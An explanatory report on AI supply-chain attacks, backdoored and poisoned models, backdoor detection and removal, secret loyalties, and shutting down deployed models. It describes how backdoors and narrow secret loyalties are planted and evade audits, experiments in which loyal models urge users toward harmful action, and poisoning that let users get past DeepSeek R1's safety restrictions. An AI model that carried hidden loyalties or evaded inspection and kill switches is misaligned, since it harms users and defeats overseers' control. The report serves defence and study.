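The project's public source code was clean. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attackers first tampered with stored files that the project's automatic build system used to turn source code into a package. This is close to Thompson's example, because a reader could have approved every line of the source and still installed the malicious version. Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024) says the discovery followed reports that the published package did not match the source code. Another user had noticed a processor running at 100%. An attack less conspicuous than generating cryptocurrency might have stayed hidden for longer.

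The second incident involved LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models from different companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two versions that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. They uploaded them directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's public source code was clean, as in the first incident. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a tool the project used to scan its own software for security problems.

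Published figures for how long the packages were available and how often they were downloaded differ. LiteLLM stated that they were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads, with 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI is probably the best source because it runs the store. The download figures are not counts of victims, since an automated system may download the same package many times.

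PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Developers can avoid this by "pinning", which means naming the exact version they want and ideally checking its digital fingerprint. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was unaffected because it used pinned packages. The analysis Willison cites found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the bad versions to be installed. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", such as refusing any package less than three days old. This would have protected users in both incidents, but it can delay urgent security fixes.

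In these two cases and the GGUF case, the attackers wanted computing power, credentials or control of a computer, none of which required training a model. But an attacker with a supplier's cloud credentials may be able to replace its model files, and one who controls a package like LiteLLM could change a model's answers before they reach the user. In the hospital, such a change would look like a fault in the model.

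### A changed list of operations

A model file may contain a computational graph, which lists the operations the model performs on its input and their order. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) of the AI security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker can add operations to the graph without changing the model's weights. These operations check for a trigger and replace the model's normal output if they find it.

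They demonstrated this on three kinds of model. For ResNet, which labels images, they took 11 pictures and made a copy of each with a coloured patch in the corner. The altered model labelled all 11 originals as before, but labelled every copy a tench, a kind of fish. The unaltered model labelled the copies correctly, so the patch alone did not cause the mistake. They also made an object detector stop reporting a person when another ordinary object was in view, and made Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 Mini produce a fixed sentence after a trigger phrase.

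Inspecting the training data would not reveal this kind of backdoor because the attacker needs no training data. The model may have been trained only on clean examples, and retraining it on them would produce a clean model, so an auditor has to examine the delivered file. In the published diagrams, the added operations appear as extra branches beside the original graph, so comparing the file with a trusted copy of the same design should expose them. Finding them is much harder when the design is new and no trusted copy exists.

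Wickens and colleagues write that the backdoor persists through fine-tuning. This is plausible, since fine-tuning normally changes the weights and not the operations, but their published examples don't include a test of it. A customer who moved only the weights into a clean copy of the design would not carry over the added operations. They also write that no kind of model is immune, but a few demonstrations can't establish that. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious.

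### A dishonest firm that does the training

An outside firm that trains a model has the most freedom to plant a backdoor, because it controls every step and delivers only the result. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a firm could hide a backdoor so well that no practical inspection would find it. They imagined a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily test the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could secretly tell applicants, for a fee, which small details to change so that the model always approves them.

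Their mathematics concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, such as +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". An honest trainer would deliver a classifier h. The dishonest one delivers h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input x and quickly find a very similar input x′ for which the answer is reversed:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the inspector's work grows no faster than a polynomial (a fixed power, roughly) in the size of the problem, which excludes methods that would take longer than the age of the universe. The definition has two versions:

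- **Query-only undetectability:** the inspector can give the classifier inputs and see its answers, but cannot look inside.
- **Undetectability with visible weights:** the inspector receives a full description of the classifier, including its design and weights, and still cannot tell.

The query-only result holds for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. An input that contains a valid signature gets whatever answer the trainer wants, and all other inputs get the normal answer.

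The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which h and h̃ differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help with making a new one. By contrast, the backdoors that researchers have taught to models through poisoned data sometimes respond to inexact versions of the trigger. However, this construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. They might discover the check without being able to pass it.

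The result for visible weights is more surprising but covers far fewer models. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer (one layer of calculations between input and output):

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of each part of the input multiplied by the corresponding random number in gᵢ. The algorithm draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts. The dishonest trainer uses the customer's data and follows the algorithm, except that the "random" numbers contain a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can adjust an input so that the cosines change sign, which reverses the decision.

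An inspector who could detect the pattern could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables). In the Fourier case, the same adjustment works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the adjustment can reuse it.

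### What the theorem leaves open for language models

The result for visible weights does not apply to today's language models. The proof relies on random numbers that training does not change, but language models have many layers, and training changes the weights throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They did prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but cannot be changed by the standard training method. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would quickly notice that it learned nothing.

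The query-only result is more general, but it is of limited use against a customer who has the weights. It also doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a product. In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a NIST project, Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron (2024) say they did the work because what these techniques mean for large deployed systems is not well understood.

In an April 2026 lecture, *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) described a new backdoor construction for some deep networks, developed with two colleagues. The network's weights follow almost the same statistical distribution as those of a network without a backdoor, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart. Here, the key is instead used to find a very different input that gets the same answer. The network must have a random first layer that compresses the input, among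 other restrictions, but its depth is not strictly limited.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get this kind of protection. The attacker relies on training to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

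Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn and there were 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. This result helps defenders less in practice, because they rarely have a representative set of triggered inputs to learn from.

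A dishonest trainer doesn't have this limitation, since it can write the weights directly. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An inspector who could see the weights still could not bring out the hidden behaviour. This is weaker than full undetectability, because the inspector may still be able to tell that something is there, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the theory as irrelevant to language models.

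### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the four researchers behind the 2022 theorem later worked on a defence that defenders could apply to every model without first deciding whether it contains a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

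Vafa's lecture illustrates the method with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few sums. Someone who needs 595 + 1431 can work around the faults without finding out where they are. They pick a random number r, use the calculator to work out (595 + r) + (1431 − r), and repeat this with many different values of r. The most common answer will almost certainly be right, even if the calculator has a fault at exactly 595 + 1431, because most of the random sums avoid the faults.

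To apply this to a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line (linear) function, the defender draws two random inputs that lie on a line with the suspicious one. The defender uses the model's answers to those two inputs to estimate the correct answer to the suspicious one, repeats this with many random pairs, and takes the median estimate. An attacker can corrupt the answer to one chosen input, but corrupting the answers to most random inputs would make the model fail an ordinary accuracy test.

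This cleaning needs no new training data, and the number of queries to the model does not grow with the number of input variables. However, the cleaned answers are less precise than the original model's. If the defender wants answers within an error δ for n input variables, the basic method requires the original model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, the original model has to be 2,000 times more precise than the cleaned answer. For functions with squares, cubes and higher powers, the loss of precision grows much faster.

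Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to produce a whole clean model when the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one made up of a limited number of strong, simple patterns. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength again from clean data, so the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the result.

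These proofs hold only if the correct answers have one of these simple forms. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few samples, but often has to assume that the correct answers have the required form. Nobody has shown that the correct reply to a medical question or a request for computer code has such a form, and many requests have no single correct reply. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that finding broader families of functions that are common in real data is an open problem. The defence shows that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable, but it does not yet give the hospital a way to clean its assistant.

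A simpler defense, proposed in the 2022 paper for backdoors that depend on very small changes to an input, is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. It fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and uses a larger change, or corrupts the model's answers for every input near the target.

### Safer formats, signatures and reproducible builds

A safer file format stores weights and settings without any instructions that run on loading. This removes the direct route that pickle files offer, but the loading software can still have flaws. The GGUF case shows that a file can carry a hidden program and a malicious chat template even if loading it runs nothing. Verma and Patel mention EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid malware in the least important digits of a model's weights. A safer format also doesn't protect against a learned backdoor.

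A digital signature on a model lets a customer check who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it since. This protects against someone who swaps the file on its way to the customer or breaks into the repository. The danger is realistic, given that Hugging Face confirmed a cyberattack in July 2026, as Fadilpašić reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026). The customer needs to get the signer's public key from somewhere the attacker does not control. Verma and Patel write that developers rarely sign models and that a signature may not cover the weights or the other software a model needs.

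The Ultralytics attack showed that a valid signature can identify where a package came from without showing that it is safe. The project's build system produced attestations, which are signed records of a package's origin. The first malicious versions had valid attestations because they came from that build system. The later ones had none because the attackers uploaded them with an old access key that nobody had cancelled. The missing attestations helped investigators, but installation tools did not yet check for attestations automatically. If a dishonest trainer signed a backdoored model, that signature would also be valid, but it would prove only who had supplied the backdoor.

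A reproducible build lets independent people put the same source code through the same process and get an identical file. Any difference suggests that somebody tampered with the build. After its incident, LiteLLM did a simpler version of this check by comparing the contents of earlier releases with the public source code. Such checks would catch the changes in both package attacks, but not malicious source code. They would also miss Thompson's backdoor if everyone used the same corrupted compiler.

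Verma and Patel recommend that model developers make their training reproducible by publishing scripts, settings and references to the data. Checking a large model this way would mean training it again, which very few customers could afford. Even then, retraining on poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor, and so would reusing the random numbers supplied by the trainer in the 2022 construction.

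To prevent that last problem, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer choose the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several independent servers generate them together. The trainer could then prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm, so the customer would not have to repeat the training. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only if the customer already knows which algorithm and data to ask for, and a hospital or supplier that hires an outside firm for its expertise usually does not know this.

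## Can a backdoor be found and removed before a model is used?

Inspectors can find some backdoors before anyone uses a model. They do best with simple backdoors in fairly small models whose weights they can examine. No method finds every kind, so a clean result is evidence only against the kinds the method can detect.

### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector with the training data can look for poisoned examples directly and check where they came from, but few inspectors have that data. In the hospital example, neither the hospital nor its supplier has the data used to train the foundation model, and an attacker might have deleted the poisoned part from even the developer's copy.

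An inspector who has the model's weights but not its training data can look for unusual patterns in the weights, record the model's internal activity as it runs, or search for a trigger. A trusted clean copy of the same model makes these methods easier because the inspector can focus on the differences, but an organisation that had a clean copy could use it instead.

Customers of a hosted model can usually only ask it questions and read the answers. Researchers call this black-box access, and they call access to the weights white-box access. A backdoor is hardest to find with black-box access, because the inspector can find the trigger only by chance.

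An inspection also covers only the model that the inspector received. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, raises the suspicion that frontier AI companies did not yet reliably stop someone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. To catch such a swap, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends comparing checksums (digital fingerprints) of the model's weights at each stage of development.

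### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested backdoor detectors for several years. In each round, NIST and its partners prepared clean and backdoored models and published some of them for the competing teams to practise on. The teams then sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained software packages. NIST ran these on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

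Reese and colleagues explain that NIST withheld the test models so that people could not solve the problem by hand, because the aim was an automatic detector. NIST also ran the detectors on the published models, which showed how far each detector had merely adapted to the models its makers already knew.

The rounds covered more kinds of model over time. The first, in June 2020, used models that classify images. Later rounds used models that judge the sentiment of a text, answer questions, find objects in images or recognise malware. The programme could not start work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and it held a large language model round in April 2024.

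One of the teams' two main approaches was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that would cause it. For an image classifier, the detector takes each label and looks for a small change that makes the model give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model has probably learned a shortcut, and the change probably resembles the trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computing power.

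Techniques that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, for example when moved from images to text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. The teams could also practise on models that NIST had prepared for the same round, an advantage most inspectors lack.

Trigger inversion is much harder on language models than on image classifiers. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels to check, but a language model can write anything. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many modern models exceed, allows more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed wording to reconstruct. For these reasons, Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models.

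### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that avoids most of this search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it extracts likely triggers from what the model has memorised. The scanner needs the model's files but not training data, a clean copy of the model or further training.

Microsoft bases the scanner on three signatures of a backdoored model:

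- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's processing of the others. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them. On a chart, this appears as two separate triangles. The model's output also becomes much more predictable.
- **Leaked training examples.** Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones, and often reproduce them, trigger included.
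- **Inexact triggers.** In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Other researchers have also found that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), such words produced harmful answers, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

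The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the resulting text will be memorised training data. The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This narrows an impossible search to a manageable list of candidates.

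In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. E measures how unpredictable the output is, with corrections for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger should lower A, E and D, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

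Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions and looks for a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, it looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share of programs with known weaknesses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, either the recurring fragments did not include the trigger or the trigger was not among the final ten.

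These results are good, but they come from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same output, so the 87.8% mostly measures how well the scanner works across different models and training methods. The last step also needs a separate test for each type of bad behaviour, and the researchers wrote only two. Two rival methods did worse in this comparison than their inventors had reported, and Microsoft's figures might also fall when other people test the scanner on other backdoors.

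Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some other types of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they did not study triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment with a backdoor that responded to a theme, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers tested the idea behind the scanner but did not run all four of its steps. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the theme, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

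Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from the model's internal activity. They assumed that the inspector knows what the backdoor does and only needs to find the circumstances that set it off. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. At that rate, a repository that scans thousands of models, nearly all of them clean, would get many false alarms.

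As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a repository has 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and uses a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The scanner flags about 109 models, of which 9 are backdoored. A flagged model is therefore about 92% likely to be clean, even though the scanner correctly clears 99% of clean models. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would wrongly flag about 500 models instead of 100.

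A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, and the repository can examine 109 models much more closely than 10,000. If the repository ran a second test on those 109 that was equally accurate but made unrelated errors, about eight backdoored models and one clean one would fail both. However, two tests that rely on the same signature will tend to make the same mistakes. Microsoft's scanner helps with the follow-up because it outputs a suspected trigger that an inspector can try.

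### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger detection on a much wider range of backdoors. They built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers included single words, longer phrases, references to a politician, a style of slang, and any mention of the person to be disparaged.

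They assumed that the inspector has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether it is backdoored. An auditor checking an open-weight model for one specific danger would be in roughly this position.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, then inserted each entry into about 150 prompts to see how often it produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

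A real inspector would probably do worse, because these researchers included the trigger on the list and put each candidate in the position used during training. Even with these advantages, the method requires about 3.6 million answers to check one model for one behaviour. Checking every pair of tokens from the same list would involve about 576 million candidates. However, some of the backdoors had never worked properly, so in a few of the failures there was little to find.

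Methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are text that gets past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor. Triggers and jailbreaks can be hard to tell apart. In one model meant to label harmful messages, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place on the list was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, and an inspector could reject it without finding the trigger.

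To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depends on its input and weights together. They call this quantity σ₁ and calculate a ratio for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

A low ratio means the candidate has largely bypassed the mechanism. Most jailbreaks had a ratio above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. This is promising, but the researchers averaged the planted triggers for each model size, so very few data points represent them in the comparison.

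They also suggest that ordinary benchmarks can reveal tampering. Backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points, while other scores barely changed. But they measured the shift against a matching clean model, which their own inspector does not have.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it has some property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known example, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in 2024. Their probes distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones in Anthropic's sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%, so given one input of each kind, a probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

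According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers needed only generic pairs of contrasting texts to train the probe. They did not have to know the trigger or show the probe any examples of the harmful behaviour. But the same source warns that the signal may be absent in other families of models, or in a backdoor designed to evade the probe.

A probe can recognise a trigger only when one appears, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger will probably never enter it before release. Probes are therefore more useful as monitors while the model is in use, when the attacker has to supply the trigger. The hospital's supplier could run one on every request and hold back a suspicious letter, if it has access to the model's internal activity.

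Detecting a trigger may not reveal which part of the model acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. A developer who removed only the features that identify the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

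### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that principals could include a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour may not have been deliberate, but it shows what an undisclosed preference might look like.

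A loyalty is harder to find than a fixed trigger because it may not have a set activation phrase or a set result. A broadly loyal model would judge for itself when and how to help its principal. For example, it might give the principal's competitors slightly worse advice, and each answer could look like an ordinary mistake. Methods that look for one input with one striking effect are poorly suited to finding such a loyalty.

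Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow loyalty, one active only in particular circumstances. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

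They then audited the models with five black-box techniques, from asking directly about hidden loyalties to having the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
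| 3 | As level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus whom the model favours | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |
| 5 | Everything above | No audit in the usual sense, only confirmation |

At the first three levels, 1,350 answers from the three models gave no sign of the loyalty. Knowing when the model would misbehave didn't help, but knowing whom it favoured helped slightly. The best result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

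Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from unmodified ones at levels 1 to 3. Even when Petri had full knowledge, the loyal models showed loyal behaviour in only 40–50% of their 20 conversations each, while the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor therefore has to compare a suspect model with a normal one, and compare how the suspect model treats the suspected principal with how it treats similar people.

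An auditor who doesn't know the principal could repeat this comparison for many candidates, but the number of tests grows quickly. Checking one model for 50 possible principals and 50 possible activating situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations. Auditors would have to start with the governments, companies and people they consider most likely to be the principal.

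The low detection rates don't prove that a fully effective loyalty would be equally hard to find. These models did not reliably show their loyalty outside conversations like those in the training data, which gave the audits less to detect. Lamerton and Roger also tested only black-box methods, so probes or other white-box techniques might do better. In January, Forethought had guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. The study makes that guess look too optimistic for narrow loyalties, but Forethought was thinking mainly of broader ones.

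Other planted behaviours may be easier to find because the models mention them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor examined 163 models with deliberately planted biases. Its success correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned its bias (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Good results on models that often mention their biases may therefore be weak evidence that an auditor can find a behaviour that someone has trained a model not to mention.

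Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, took samples of 100, and had another language model rate how concerning each conversation was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but one alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation.

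This helps developers that keep complete records of their training data, but not customers who have only the finished model. It may also fail against subtler attacks. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model had exact information about how the poisoning worked and still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

### Who might plant a loyalty, and whether it would work

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have large budgets, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging important technology, and they can recruit a developer's staff. The main reason for states to hold back is that being caught would harm their diplomatic relations.

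The same assessment rates insiders as moderately likely attackers. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. An attacker with that access can influence the model much more precisely than someone who plants text on the web. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also singles out people with access, cover and lasting power, and predicts that several states will have covert insiders at frontier AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

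These are judgements about motive and opportunity, since nobody has confirmed a planted loyalty in a deployed model. There is one reported case of simpler tampering, which did not make the model loyal to anyone. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and in 2025 this let users get past the model's safety restrictions. The case seems to conflict with Reese and colleagues' statement that nobody had reported hidden triggers outside research settings, unless a security researcher's demonstration counts as research.

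An attacker may also be unable to create a broad loyalty that works reliably. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the awareness of their situation, intelligence and independence to scheme for somebody else, though they expected this to change soon. They also questioned whether an outsider could create such a loyalty through pretraining data, because an outsider can't control which text the developer keeps or what the model learns from it.

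Lamerton and Roger's results support some of this doubt. A simple backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, but the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70% and was still unreliable in unfamiliar settings. A broad loyalty would presumably be harder to instil, and the extra data would give a careful developer more chances to notice it.

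But a large model already contains a lot of information about well-known governments, companies and people, including what they want, so an attacker only has to train it to act on that information. More capable models may therefore need less training of this kind, so the difficulty of instilling a loyalty in small models is weak evidence that it would be difficult in larger ones.

### What retraining removes and what it may leave

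A model may still be unsafe to use after its backdoor is found. TrojAI held separate rounds on removal in 2024, first for image classifiers and then for language models, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal methods can reduce the threat, but that nobody can remove a backdoor without damaging the model and be certain that nothing remains.

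Removing a backdoor is easiest when the developer knows its trigger, because the developer can then train the model to respond normally to the trigger and test whether it does. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger, then uses that trigger in two further defences. Because triggers are inexact, a scanner may find a phrase that only resembles the real one, and training against that phrase might not remove the response to the original.

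*Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor when the trainer does not know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed more of the backdoor in the models tested. In this method, the trainer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The trainer needs to know which behaviour to provoke, but not what the trigger is.

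Forethought suggests that a developer could plant several triggers of its own and then train them all out, hoping that this also removes any unknown trigger. It lists this idea as a question for research.

Developers can also try cutting out parts of the network. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention components from their models, the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. The success rate of backdoors that change the tone of answers fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in the test score. When the researchers removed 90% of the components, the success rate of the tone-changing backdoors rose to 61–81%, even though the models did no better than chance on general knowledge.

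Retraining can also leave a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger, as happened in some of the poisoning experiments. If the hospital's supplier retrains the model to ignore a suspicious phrase and a second scan finds nothing, the supplier still can't tell whether the backdoor is gone unless it knows the exact trigger and tests it.

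## How is a deployed model shut down, restricted or rolled back?

A supplier that can't rule out a backdoor in its model, or finds another serious fault after release, may have to restrict, replace or stop the model while people are using it. If the model is hosted, the company that runs it can usually do this with a few commands. It is harder to decide what to stop, know what else depends on it, and have a safe version ready to restore.

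### Where a system can be stopped

A large AI service has no single off switch. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches into levels, from the physical infrastructure a system needs up to the software and communications that let it act. The table follows this approach for the hospital's assistant, assuming it is hosted and can file letters in patients' records by itself.

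| Level | Who controls it | Narrow use | Broad use | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The company selling the service | Block one user | Close the hospital's account | Work by everyone who shares the account |
| Model service | The developer or cloud host | Refuse certain requests | Withdraw the model | Every product built on the model |
| Agent software and credentials | The supplier or the hospital | End one session | Cancel all the agent's passwords and keys | Half-finished tasks, and other programs that use the same keys |
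| Network | The hospital, the host or an internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Unrelated traffic |
| Computers | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the data centre | Other customers' work |
| Power supply | The data-centre operator or the electricity company | Switch off one group of machines | Cut power to the site | Everything on the site |

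Restricting an account is usually the quickest step, but the developer may be unable to see who is causing the trouble. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note that the users of a product built on a model can be harder to identify than the developer's paying customers. If someone misuses the hospital's assistant with a stolen password, the foundation model's developer may see only the supplier's account. The developer then has to ask the supplier to block the right person, or cut off every hospital that the supplier serves.

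An agent needs software to carry out the model's commands and credentials to get into other systems. Ending its session stops new commands, but programs it has already started may keep running, and its credentials still work for anyone who has copied them. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The seller says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

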